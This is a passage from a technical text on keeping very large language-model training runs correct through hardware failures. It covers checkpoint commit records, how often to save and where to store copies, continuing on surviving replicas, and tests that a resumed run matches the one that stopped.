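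The best reply to Borrill is that, whatever the true numbers are, an incomplete save does harm only if a loader accepts it, and a commit record prevents that. Even if 63 percent of saves failed, the run would still complete more than a third of them. It would lose more work after each failure, but it would not resume from a corrupted state. Borrill's own remedy is almost the same: each part sends a coordinator a hash of what it has saved, and the coordinator declares the checkpoint valid only if every part has reported. Borrill acknowledges that this is two-phase commit, a long-established technique. The argument is therefore a good reason to use a commit record, but it gives little reason to distrust runs that already have one.

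The reply does make assumptions of its own:

- The frozen copy came from a single step.
- The coordinator waited for every shard.
- The drives kept what they confirmed, or the loader checks the hashes.
- An older complete checkpoint still exists.
- Every program that loads a checkpoint looks for the commit record.

The last assumption is the easiest to break. The training software may check the record every time, but a script that loads the model for a safety test may read the parameter files directly. The script could then test an unfinished checkpoint that the training software would reject.

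### How much a mixed checkpoint matters

In Borrill's example, everything is restored from step 1,000 except one shard of Adam's running average of gradients, which is restored from step 999. The paper puts the resulting error at 9 percent of a gradient, but with β₁ = 0.9 it is more exactly 9 percent of the difference between that gradient and the old average. Borrill says the error compounds, but in the running average itself it shrinks by a tenth at every step, so less than 1 percent of it remains after 44 steps. The parameters it moved in the meantime stay slightly displaced.

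*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines layers saved at different training steps. It saves a layer only when that layer has changed by about 0.1 percent since its last save. After a failure, it loads the newest copy of each layer with that layer's own optimizer state. Most of these copies are at most about 200 steps old, and none is older than 1,000 steps. The loss after a restart stayed within 0.54 percent of the loss in an uninterrupted run.

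That result shows that a mixture doesn't always ruin a model, but it comes from fine-tuning, where a finished model changes slowly. Early in training, 200 steps can change a model a great deal. Sun and colleagues also choose which parts to mix, keep each layer with its matching averages and know the age of each layer. An accidental mixture has none of these safeguards. Deliberate and accidental mixtures both fail the strict test of integrity, because the restored run differs from the one that stopped.

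### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on pauses, and saving too rarely wastes the work done since the last checkpoint. Let C be the pause for each save, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the fraction of time lost is about

C/T + T/(2M)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula, T = √(2CM).

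The example run has a failure about every 9,170 seconds. If each save pauses the run for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 9,170) = 428 seconds, or about 7 minutes, and 4.7 percent of the run's time is lost. At the run's actual interval of 33 minutes, pauses take up 0.5 percent of the time and repeated work takes up 10.9 percent, for a total of about 11 percent. The extra loss is equivalent to leaving about 2,200 GPUs idle. Saving every minute would raise the loss to 17 percent.

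Lee and colleagues use a later formula that also counts the time needed to restart. If a restart takes ten minutes, their formula gives a best interval of 7.5 minutes, so Young's simpler formula is good enough here. The failure rate makes a bigger difference. At the higher rate from Meta's general research cluster, Young's formula gives an interval of about 4 minutes and a loss of 8 percent.

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar estimate for the training of Meta's Llama 3. The run would have wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interval Meta had used in earlier work, and more than 300,000 even at the best interval, every 32 steps.

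### Saving in the background

Writing the whole 14-terabyte checkpoint to storage during a 10-second pause would require a speed of 1.4 terabytes per second, which few systems could reach. Training can instead pause only while the GPUs copy their state into server memory, then continue while the servers write the files. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that DeepSpeed, a common training framework, nevertheless interrupts training while it captures a checkpoint.

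If background saving cuts the pause to one second, Young's formula gives an interval of 135 seconds between saves and a loss of only 1.5 percent. But this leaves out the time it takes to write the files. A power cut before they are complete sends the run back to the previous checkpoint. If writing takes two minutes, the run loses two more minutes of work per failure on average, and the total loss rises to about 2.8 percent. Storage would also have to accept more than 100 gigabytes per second, almost without a break. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that one save has to finish before the next begins, or unfinished copies would fill the servers' memory.

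Copying in the background also slows the GPUs down. On their 6.9-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that copying the state at every step made training 7.1 percent slower when the GPUs waited for the copy and 6.7 percent slower when they did not.

*Checkmate* keeps a second copy of the model on a separate group of ordinary servers, so it doesn't have to copy the model from the GPUs. Network switches send these servers a duplicate of each step's combined gradients, and the servers use them to apply the same updates to their copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues saved the model at every step this way with almost no slowdown, but they tested it on only 12 GPU servers and four ordinary ones.

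More frequent saving makes the commit record more important. If the example run saved every 7 minutes and each save took two minutes in the background, 28 percent of interruptions would come during a save, compared with 6 percent at the 33-minute interval.

### Where to keep the copies

No single storage location is both fast and safe. Memory is fast but loses its data when power fails, while a distant site survives almost anything but takes longer to reach. The table assumes that all four halls are in one region.

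| Location of the copy | Program crashes | Server fails | Hall loses power | Hall is destroyed | Region is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's own memory | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Memory of another server in the same hall | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Memory of a server in another hall | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Server's own drives | Survives | Often intact but out of reach | Out of reach until power returns | Lost | Lost |
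| Shared storage in the same hall | Survives | Survives | Out of reach until power returns | Lost | Lost |
| Storage in another region | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Choosing servers at random can put both copies of a shard in the same failure domain. Suppose the example run divides a checkpoint into 256 shards of 55 gigabytes and keeps two copies of each in the memory of servers chosen at random from the four halls. For any one shard, the chance that both copies are in a particular hall is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If that hall loses power, the chance that all 256 shards survive is (15/16)²⁵⁶, or about one in 15 million. On average, 16 shards would be lost, and the run could not restore the checkpoint from the other 240.

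A third random copy hardly helps, since the run would still lose at least one shard 98 percent of the time. But if the software always places each shard's two copies in different halls, at least one copy of every shard survives the loss of any one hall. This takes the same amount of memory as placing two copies at random.

Copying checkpoints to another hall adds traffic between halls. Sending 14 terabytes every 33 minutes takes an average of 7 gigabytes per second, but sending it at every step would take 700 gigabytes per second. Han and colleagues avoid this traffic by placing the second copy in the same rack as the first. They reason that single servers fail far more often than racks, and they rely on remote storage when a whole rack goes down. This is sensible as long as the remote checkpoint is recent. If a hall were lost, the run would go back to the last checkpoint that had reached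 remote storage, even if newer ones had been in memory.

A copy in another region need not be much older than the local one. Sending 14 terabytes over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 19 minutes, so the example run, which saves a checkpoint every 33 minutes, could send every checkpoint to another region.

When checkpoints are stored in several places, servers may come back from a failure with different newest versions. *TierCheck* has every process report the newest full checkpoint it can reach, and all of them load the oldest of the reported versions. If 2,047 processes can reach step 49,100 and one can reach only step 49,000, they all return to 49,000. Without such a rule, each process might load the newest shard it could find, and the resulting checkpoint would mix shards from different steps even though every file was intact.

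*TierCheck* also saves small updates between full checkpoints so that less work is lost. To keep them small, it stores only the largest 1 percent or so of entries in each large gradient and rounds the entries of small gradients. After a failure, it applies these reduced gradients to the last full checkpoint. In tests on 16 GPUs, Han and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, but they acknowledge that the restored state does not match the lost state bit for bit. A developer who needs an exact match would have to restart from the full checkpoint and repeat the steps since then.

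## Losing machines in the middle of a step and continuing on the rest

A run needs to load a checkpoint only if it has lost part of its training state, and many failures don't cause such a loss. When one server of the example run dies, 15 other servers still hold the same 55 gigabytes of state, only seconds old. The run can continue from those copies if they are complete and all belong to the same step. Whether they are depends on when the server died.

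### Where in the step the failure falls

If a failure happens while the GPUs are still computing gradients, the example run loses at most 20 seconds of work, because the remaining GPUs can start the step again.

A failure during the gradient exchange may leave some GPUs with the combined gradients and others without. No parameter has changed yet, so the run can still repeat the step, as long as every GPU repeats it. If only a network card has failed, the software may be able to finish the exchange. *R2CC* (2025) describes a communication library that moves an interrupted exchange to a backup connection. In a test on a small language model, the combined gradient was bit-identical to that of a run without the failure. Later steps differed by ordinary rounding, because the new routes changed the order of the additions.

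A failure during the update is harder to repair because it leaves a mixture of old and new values. Repeating the whole update would not fix this, because it would update some parameters twice. If the update takes about 0.4 percent of the step, as Kim and colleagues measured, about two of the example run's 565 interruptions would happen during an update.

### Finishing an interrupted update

Kim and colleagues built Leto to handle failures in which a training process dies but its GPU still works. A separate program on the same server owns the memory that holds the parameters and optimizer state, so they remain in memory after the training process dies. A partly started standby process then takes over.

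Leto also keeps parity data in the server's ordinary memory. This is redundant data that software can use to rebuild memory pages that have become unreadable. By default, Leto keeps 16 pages of parity for each group of 1,024 memory pages and can rebuild up to 16 lost pages per group.

Before the update, each GPU also computes parity for its gradients, and all the GPUs wait for one another so that no parameter changes until every gradient is recoverable. Each GPU then updates its state in small chunks. For each chunk, it copies the old values into an undo buffer, updates the chunk, computes the matching parity and marks the chunk as finished. If the process dies, its replacement restores the interrupted chunk from the undo buffer and continues from there. All the GPUs complete the same update without returning to a checkpoint.

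This slowed training by 0.6 percent, compared with about 7 percent for copying the whole state at every step. Recovery on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs took 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based alternative for each model.

To test whether the recovered state was right, Kim and colleagues killed a process in the middle of its update every ten steps and made 16 pages per group unreadable. Over 100 steps, the loss matched that of a run without failures. When they repeated the test with the parity but without the chunk-by-chunk procedure, the loss went wrong at the step after the first failure and was not a valid number from then on. An error that large is easy to see, but a half-finished update that disturbed only a few parameters might leave the loss looking normal.

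Leto works only if the hardware survives. If a hall loses power, its machines lose the contents of their memory, and Leto has nothing to reattach to. Estimates of how often hardware survives a failure vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite one report in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73 percent.

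### Stopping everyone or dropping the damaged replicas

After losing hardware, most developers restart the whole job from a checkpoint, which returns all the replicas to the same step but repeats the work done since that checkpoint. They can instead remove the damaged replicas and let the others continue training.

Standard software rarely lets a run continue on the remaining machines. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, killed one worker in each of eight training setups on eight GPUs. Six setups stopped completely, and their surviving workers took about 600 seconds, PyTorch's default time limit, to detect the failure. In the example run, such a wait would waste about 5,500 GPU-hours. Setting the limit to 30 seconds in the program itself reduced detection time to 30 seconds, but changing the environment variable NCCL_TIMEOUT had no effect, despite its name.

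The other two setups kept running. In one, a central server collected the gradients and dropped any worker that missed a five-second deadline. Total speed fell by 14 percent, about what one worker in seven contributes. In the other, each worker exchanged parameters only with its neighbours. After the crash, this setup processed 18 percent more examples per second because two workers had one fewer partner to wait for, but its loss fell no faster than in a run with no crash, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well a damaged run is learning.

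Aljbab and Barrak also compared eight recovery methods and found that none was best in every case. In one common setup, saving to disk slowed training by 0.5 percent, while keeping a copy in another worker's memory slowed it by 3.8 percent. Restoring took about 17 milliseconds from memory and 155 from disk, but that difference hardly matters when detecting a failure can take minutes. A third method saved only when a warning arrived, so it added no regular overhead. The save took 0.9 seconds of a two-second warning, but a sudden power cut comes with no warning. These comparisons are a better guide to the trade-offs than to exact times, because Aljbab and Barrak calculated most recovery times instead of measuring them, and no GPU held more than 2.7 gigabytes of state.

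### How Meta's replicas go on without one another

Salpekar and colleagues designed their method for about 100,000 GPUs, where restarting them all takes too long. If a GPU sends nothing for 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, the others treat it as failed. The lead GPU in each surviving replica then checks whether every other GPU in the replica has finished the gradient exchange. If all of them have, the replica applies the update and moves on; otherwise, they all discard their gradients and retry the step. Discarding is safe because no GPU changes a parameter before this check.

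PyTorch's open library torchft has the same safeguard. After computing the gradients, the program must get permission before it applies the update, and it skips the step if an error has been reported.

Each replica votes separately, so the replicas can end up one step apart. In Meta's example, a GPU in replica 0 fails during step 99, after finishing its exchange with replica 1 but not with replicas 2 and 3. Replica 1 goes on to step 100 while replicas 2 and 3 prepare to repeat step 99. Meta lets the leading replica train and makes the others catch up, whereas a synchronous system would have to bring all replicas to the same step before continuing.

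At the start of each step, every replica reports its step number to a coordinating service. Those with the highest number count as healthy and start training. A replica that is behind copies a healthy replica's state from the end of the previous step, and sends zeros when the healthy replicas send their gradients at the end of the current one. It then receives the same combined gradient as the others and applies it to the same state, so it finishes with the same parameters and running averages, even though it trained on no text during that step.

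A replica that Meta has rebuilt with replacement GPUs rejoins in the same way. The copying must finish within one step so that the other replicas don't have to wait. In the example run, that would mean moving 14 terabytes in 20 seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes per second for each of the replica's 256 servers.

Meta also requires the run to train on each batch exactly once. The run keeps a small file of data positions, and a failed replica resumes reading its own text from the position recorded there.

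This rule is hard to keep because a replica's text can count toward a step that the replica did not complete. Meta's exchange passes the gradients around a ring, and a GPU finishes only when it holds the complete sum. If replica 1 finishes step 99, its sum includes the gradients from replicas 0, 2 and 3, even if they did not finish. If they trained on that step's text again after catching up, it would count twice. The position file therefore has to record which text went into an accepted update, rather than which step each replica completed.

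A broken network link can cut off a hall whose machines all still work. If the four replicas there treated the other 12 as failed, both groups could go on training and produce two different models with the same step numbers. A coordinating service prevents this if every replica needs its permission to start a step. According to PyTorch, a change of membership is safe only if at least one replica belongs to both the old group and the new one, since otherwise no replica in the new group has the current state. PyTorch also warns that the coordinator in its library is a single point of failure. A developer should therefore plan for the loss of the hall that houses it.

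### What Meta measured

Meta tested the method on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas across four buildings, by killing one replica and later letting it return. Salpekar and colleagues report a total stall of about 3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for restarting the whole job. At one failure every 18 minutes, restarting everyone leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. With the new method, the run trains for 8 minutes with all 12 replicas and for 7 minutes with 11, so the effective training time is

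(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent

The individual measurements add up to a longer stall of about 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which would reduce the effective time to 72 percent. The surviving replicas took about 3 minutes to detect the failure and redo the step, and the lost replica's return delayed all the replicas by another 100 seconds. The power smoother and a software bug caused 90 seconds of the 3 minutes. Meta has found remedies for both, which would bring the total close to 3 minutes, but it had not yet repeated the test at full scale, so the 80 percent figure is a forecast.

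The method's value also depends on the failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, the method would raise effective time from 80 to 93 percent. At the size of the example run, Meta loses only 3 to 5 percent of its GPU time with ordinary restarts, so the method could recover little from single-server failures. Dropping whole replicas also idles working hardware, since one dead GPU in the example run would take 2,047 working ones out of service. Smaller replicas would waste less, but each GPU would have to hold a larger share of the model. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

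To test whether losing replicas harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues trained models with three billion active parameters on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens (pieces of words). They began killing replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest case, three replicas were missing at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The model's loss fluctuated more for short periods, but over the whole run, neither the loss nor the scores on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text differed noticeably from those of an undisturbed run trained on the same amount of text.

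That is good evidence that the method doesn't damage general ability in small models. Salpekar and colleagues concede that it is questionable whether the result carries over to full scale, where they had the resources for only one short run. They also didn't measure refusals, deception or dangerous abilities. Two models with the same average loss can still differ in these respects, so a safety check has to test the model that the disturbed run produced.

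### Google's groups that never wait

Meta's replicas differ for about a step and then become identical again. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a looser arrangement in which the groups' copies of the model differ most of the time. Each group, called a learner, trains on its own text with its own optimizer. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version of the model.

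Google divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step the learners send one fragment to the syncer, so each fragment is synced every 24 steps. The syncer calculates how much each learner has changed that fragment, combines the changes and sends back a new version that replaces the learners' copies. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text and leaves out any that are missing. The syncer can proceed with a single learner, although it normally waits briefly for others.

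In a test on chips of different speeds, a model trained with this brief wait scored 55.3 on text tasks and 37.0 on vision tasks, compared with 51.4 and 25.7 for a model trained without it. The hardware was busy all the time in both cases.

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with stale parameters and running averages. Fresh fragments replace the parameters over the next 24 steps, while the averages catch up only as the learner trains. After a long interruption, the learner copies both from a healthy one. Google limits how long this may take, so that a returning learner is never more out of date than the others are allowed to be.

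Such a run cannot meet the requirement that all parts of the training state belong to the same step, so Google instead limits how stale any part may be. To make the run repeatable, the software records which learners contributed to each update and when each learner received it. Replaying this "event tape" gives bit-identical results.

Google tested the design with simulated failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year, nearly ten times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would then have a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster would spend 88 percent of its time on useful steps. With conventional training, it would spend 58 percent if training could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later, and 27 percent if it could not.

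In the matching training test, Google removed parts of a real but much smaller cluster on the schedule the simulation had produced. A five-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, while a conventional run under the same failures scored 69.7 and 59.4. These differences are about as large as those between runs with and without failures, so they are not evidence of lasting harm.

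The simulation makes individual chips fail at random and removes only the small group of chips around each one. It doesn't include a fire that disables a quarter of the cluster and perhaps part of the syncer. It also assumes that a participant is either present or absent, but a partly working hall may do more harm than one that has failed completely. *Agora* (2026), which describes training over the internet, deliberately made the exchanges themselves fail. When a large share of them failed, learning stalled for about 3,000 steps and recovered its earlier pace only after the faulty participants had been removed.

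### One hall of the example run goes dark

Suppose the example run uses Meta's method and one hall loses power. The run loses four replicas and keeps 12, each with the full 14 terabytes of parameters and optimizer state. Even if the power fails during an update, the remaining replicas aren't corrupted, because each already has the combined gradient and changes only its own copy. After a stall of a few minutes, the run continues with 75 percent of its computing power.

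Each step now uses 75 percent of the usual text, and the effect on training depends on a small detail of the software. Meta's replicas exchange a sum of gradients. If g₁ to g₁₆ are the gradients from the 16 replicas, the run normally uses

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₆) / 16

If the program adds up only 12 gradients but still divides by 16, the result is a quarter too small. Dividing by 12 restores the right size, but the gradient is noisier because it averages over less text. The noise in an average over n replicas is proportional to 1/√n, so it rises by about 15 percent (a factor of √(16/12)). The table shows the gradient's size and noise relative to the normal run.

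| What the run does | Size of the gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 16 replicas | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 12 gradients and divides by 16 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Adds 12 gradients and divides by 12 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Gives each of the 12 replicas a third more text and divides by 12 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong divisor does less lasting harm with Adam than with a simpler optimizer. Adam divides the average gradient m by √v, and both shrink in the same proportion, so the error eventually cancels out. But m usually adapts much faster than v. Until v catches up, the updates are up to a quarter too small after the hall fails and up to a third too large after it returns, and none of this would trigger an alarm.

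The same mistake is possible while replicas are rejoining. At that step all 16 take part in the exchange, but four of them send zeros, so the program has to divide by the 12 that trained on text, not by 16.

Even with the right divisor, the developer has to decide whether to change the learning rate. Salpekar and colleagues tried multiplying it by the share of healthy replicas, here 0.75, and by the square root of that share, here 0.87. The square root generally worked better and smoothed out the fluctuations. With a simple optimizer, a learning rate 13 percent lower exactly offsets noise 15 percent higher, since 0.87 × 1.15 = 1. With Adam, where noise makes up most of the gradient, √v grows with the noise, and this alone cuts the average movement per step to 87 percent. The lower learning rate brings it down to 75 percent. Since the step also contains 75 percent as much text, the model moves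 about as far per word as it did before.

The option in the last row of the table avoids the question by keeping the batch at its planned size. *Chameleon* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this data rerouting, and it means that the healthy replicas process the failed machines' share of the text. Each step in the example run would take around 27 seconds, about a third longer than before, but the run would process as much text per hour as with the smaller batch. Apart from rounding, it would compute the same updates as a run that had lost no machines, so rerouting is the better choice for integrity where the software supports it. The evidence for its speed comes from a much smaller system of 32 chips, on which the paper tested a program that chooses between rerouting and rearranging the whole job. That program stayed within 11 percent of normal speed.

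### The text that the lost replicas had not read

If the power comes back after six hours, the run has completed about 1,080 steps without the four replicas. Under Meta's rule, they resume their own text where they stopped, so no text is lost, but they stay that many batches behind the others and finish their text later. The lag hardly matters if the data has the same mixture throughout. If the developer planned to change the mixture late in training, the four replicas would still be reading the old mixture after the others had moved to the new one. Meta regards this kind of lag as a minor problem because only a replica that failed much more often than the rest would fall far behind. A long outage of one hall would put four replicas far behind at once.

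Suppose a hall burns down halfway through the two-month run and its replicas never resume. The text those replicas had not yet processed is a quarter of the remaining text, or 12.5 percent of all the text planned for the run. If the developer stops at the planned step count, the model is never trained on that text. The model gets somewhat less training if text was assigned to replicas at random, but it could miss most of one language or subject if text was assigned by source.

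To use all the text, the developer has to divide the unread part among the 12 surviving replicas. The run then needs about 43,000 more steps at the smaller batch size, or ten more days. The learning-rate schedule also has to change, because it normally follows the step count and would end too soon. All of this depends on the position file, so the developer should keep a copy outside the hall it describes.

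### When the halls share one optimizer state

The run could continue only because every replica held a complete copy of the optimizer state and the high-precision parameters. If the run had divided these among its replicas to save memory, the lost hall would have held the only copy of 3 terabytes of that data, and the surviving replicas could not have recovered it by voting.

The timing of the failure within the step also matters more in this layout. Each replica updates only its own part of the parameters and then sends the new values to all the others. If the hall fails before sending its new values, the surviving GPUs have new values for three quarters of the model and old ones for the rest.

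A program could fill in the missing running averages with zeros and continue the run, since every replica still has the working copy of the parameters. But this would change the course of the run. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a common setting, the next update would move almost every parameter in that quarter by about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small its gradient (0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2).

Spare copies in memory can prevent the loss if the developer places them well. *PHOENIX* (2026) by default copies each part of the optimizer state to the next replica in a ring, which protects against the failure of any one server. If the example run's ring listed the replicas hall by hall, three of the four replicas in each hall would keep their spare copies in the same hall. A power cut in one hall would then destroy both copies of 2.25 terabytes of optimizer state. Every part would survive if neighbours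 in the ring were always in different halls, but refreshing all the copies at every step would then send about 600 gigabytes per second between halls.

Without such copies, the 12 surviving replicas have to discard their newer state and return to the last complete checkpoint. With a save every 100 steps, this layout would lose about 17 minutes of training on average, plus the time to restart, whereas the first layout lost a few minutes to the same power cut.

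## Restarting from a checkpoint and testing that it is the same run

The example run restarts about 565 times in two months, too often for an engineer to supervise every restart. At Poolside, software replaces the failed machines and resumes from the latest checkpoint without human involvement. The software has to choose a checkpoint, verify it, restore each part of the training state as well as the code and configuration, reconnect the GPUs, and run a test before it continues training.

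### The restart checklist

The run should normally restart from the newest checkpoint with a valid commit record, and every server has to load the same one. Restarting from the checkpoint with the best test score instead would change the run. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes a speech-recognition project, gives this as one reason two jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000. That project treats every continuation as a separate experiment. The developer of a run with hundreds of restarts can't do that, and so needs evidence that the restarts made no difference.

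Each server then hashes the shard it has loaded and compares the result with the manifest. At Poolside, only one replica reads the checkpoint from storage, and it sends the parameters to the others over the network. This avoids overloading the storage, but a read error could spread to every replica. Comparing the replicas with one another would not reveal such an error, so the software has to compare them with hashes from the time of the save.

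The software restores the parts of the training state separately, so one part can come back wrong while the rest are right.

| Part | What may go wrong | Likely effect on the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Some keep random starting values or load in the wrong arrangement | A jump, then a normal-looking fall |
| Precise copy of the parameters | The software rebuilds it from the two-byte copy, which changes parameters by up to 0.4 percent | Little or none |
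| Running averages | They start again from zero | A brief disturbance or none |
| Step count | It starts again at 1 | A small deviation that may last for hours |
| Learning-rate schedule | It starts again from the beginning | Late in a run, a flat stretch and then a rise as the rate climbs back to its peak |
| Random-number state | All replicas get the same seed and may draw the same text | More noise or none |
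| Position in the data | The run repeats or skips text | A slight dip for repeated text, nothing for skipped text |

The loss can fall even when the parameters contain a large error. Wen and colleagues describe loading code that swapped the rows and columns of some parameter tables in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The tables were square, so no size check caught the mistake. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the tests for stable training. Comparing the first loss with its expected value would have exposed the fault.

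A checkpoint that holds only the parameters omits the running averages by design. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) calls such checkpoints the realistic choice for computers with little power or bandwidth.

Small errors add up if they recur at every restart. Suppose the parameters go back to the checkpoint but the data position stays where it was when the hardware failed. The run then skips about 50 steps' worth of text each time. No single gap would show in the loss, but after 565 restarts the run would have missed about 28,000 steps' worth, more than a tenth of the planned text.

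Restoring the code and configuration includes restoring every library's version. Wen and colleagues warn that a library older than the training code expects can change the results without raising an error, and a replacement server may well have an older version installed. Settings can also be missing from the record. The surviving notebook for *CropCop* doesn't include the optimizer's β₁ and β₂, so nobody can be certain of continuing that training exactly.

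The GPUs can test the reconnected network by computing a sum whose answer is already known. If replica 1 contributes 1, replica 2 contributes 2 and so on, all 16 replicas must receive 136. A total of 131 would suggest that replica 5 is missing. Wen and colleagues test communication in a similar way and require the exact result on every GPU.

The last test is to compute the loss on the first batch after the checkpoint and compare it with the value in the log, which is usually there because the run had trained on that batch before it failed. If the run then continues, it will repeat some step numbers from before the failure. *AutoRL* (2026), a system in which AI agents manage training experiments, separates the two histories by recording the parent run and checkpoint of every resumed run.

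### Five resume faults that raised no alarm

Amazon's Plumbline system compares each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the official model files or a separate calculation at higher precision. Before it loads a model, it fills every parameter with an invalid value, so any parameter the loader skips will still be invalid afterward. To test the export of a finished model, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero, which should leave the parameters unchanged, and then compares the exported parameters with the originals. To test a restart, it compares every GPU's state right after the save, bit for bit, with its state after the reload. If a comparison cannot finish, Plumbline reports the result as inconclusive.

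In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues found five faults in which the resumed state differed from the checkpoint, and none raised an error. The faults affected progress counters, including the learning-rate schedule, data position and optimizer step count, as well as a table of word representations divided among the GPUs. The bit-for-bit restart test was the first check to reveal each one.

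In one of the five cases, GLM-5.3-Flash's optimizer did not restore its step count when the run kept the optimizer state in ordinary server memory. The loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 percent. Wen and colleagues note that one of NVIDIA's verification procedures requires a resumed run to stay within 1 percent of an uninterrupted one. That limit would probably have caught this fault, but it is 50 times the normal variation, so a milder fault could pass.

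Longer trial runs were poor at finding silent problems. Wen and colleagues found 32, of which they first detected 29 by comparing individual parts, two by reading the code, and only one by whole-run tests, which included runs of 100 steps. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the whole-run tests.

These results come from newly released models on software that had only just begun to support them, so they don't give a fault rate for a mature training system. But the biggest training runs often use new model designs too, and their developers have no official release to compare with. Those developers can still use the restart test, because it needs only the run's own saved state.

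### Silent software errors that the loss does not show

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from sound training programs and checks whether another program satisfies them as it trains. One such rule is that copies of the same layer on different GPUs must stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Detectors that tracked loss, accuracy and similar metrics together detected only two.

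Both of the errors that TrainCheck missed could matter in a restart. One was a miscalculation of the total number of steps, which ended training early. The other left some parameters out of the saved checkpoint file while training continued correctly. TrainCheck follows the main training calculation, so it would need to be combined with a test of saving and loading.

Testing before training begins catches fewer errors. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 checks on a single batch, and concludes that such tests could catch only 3 of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection.

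Restarting on fewer machines can also expose an old software fault and change the model, even if every file is intact. During the training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, a bug limited the size of certain gradients on only one GPU in each group. Some small layers that should have been identical on all the GPUs drifted apart, and nobody noticed for 10 days. Jiang and colleagues explain that this kind of drift becomes visible only when someone merges the pieces of the model, either at the end of training or earlier if a GPU failure forces the run onto a different layout. In a small reproduction, merging the drifted copies changed validation loss by 1.1 percent after 2,000 steps and by 3.1 percent after 4,000.

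*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors in a distributed program by comparing it with a simpler version that runs on one GPU. Both versions run for one step with the same parameters and text, and the tool compares their results layer by layer. Rounding makes small differences inevitable, so the tool estimates their size by running the simple version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. If the distributed and simple versions differ by much more than these two runs do, there is probably a bug.

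TTrace found 11 known silent bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. With one of the known bugs, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to move 3 percent away from the correct curve, but TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. However, one GPU can't hold a trillion-parameter model, so a developer would have to test a smaller version. That test can show that the software calculates correctly, but not that a particular restart loaded the right state.

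### Poolside's extra conversion

The extra conversion in Poolside's checkpoint code was a far smaller fault than any of these. It left one replica's β constants as eight-byte numbers, while the others had four-byte ones, which store 0.9 as about 0.89999998. The replicas received the same gradients but calculated slightly different updates. Because they exchange gradients and not parameters, nothing corrected the resulting differences between their parameters.

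Poolside caught the drift by periodically comparing parameter hashes across replicas, which worked only because the replicas differed. If all of them had loaded the same wrong constant, or had restarted their step counts at 1, their hashes would have matched. A run therefore needs to compare the reloaded state with the saved state as well as comparing replicas, because the two tests catch different faults.

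### A step count that starts again at 1

The effect of a lost step count can be calculated for Adam. At step t, Adam moves a parameter by the learning rate times

[m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] / √[v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)]

Late in a run, β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ are practically zero, so the two corrections drop out and leave m/√v.

Now suppose that a restart keeps m and v but sets the count back to 1. At the k-th step after the restart, Adam corrects the averages as if they had started from zero k steps ago. The update is then its proper size multiplied by

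√(1 − β₂ᵏ) / (1 − β₁ᵏ)

With β₁ = 0.9, the first step divides m by 0.1, making it 10 times too large. If β₂ = 0.95, the same step makes √v too large by a factor of 1/√0.05, or 4.47, so the update is 10/4.47 = 2.24 times its proper size. If β₂ = 0.999, √v is too large by a factor of 1/√0.001, or 31.6, so the update is 10/31.6 = 0.32 times its proper size. The table shows how the error fades, with 1 as the proper update size.

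| Steps since the restart | Update size if β₂ = 0.95 | Update size if β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With β₂ = 0.95, the updates start too large, become slightly too small after eight steps and are within 1 percent of their proper size after 76 steps, or 25 minutes in the example run. With β₂ = 0.999, the error grows until the twelfth step and takes about 3,900 steps, or 22 hours, to shrink to 1 percent.

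The example run restarts about every 460 steps, so in the slower case the next restart would usually come long before the error faded. If the restarts were evenly spaced and each one reset the count, the updates would average about 42 percent of their proper size. In effect, the model would train for two months at less than half the planned learning rate. Its loss would still fall, but more slowly than it should.

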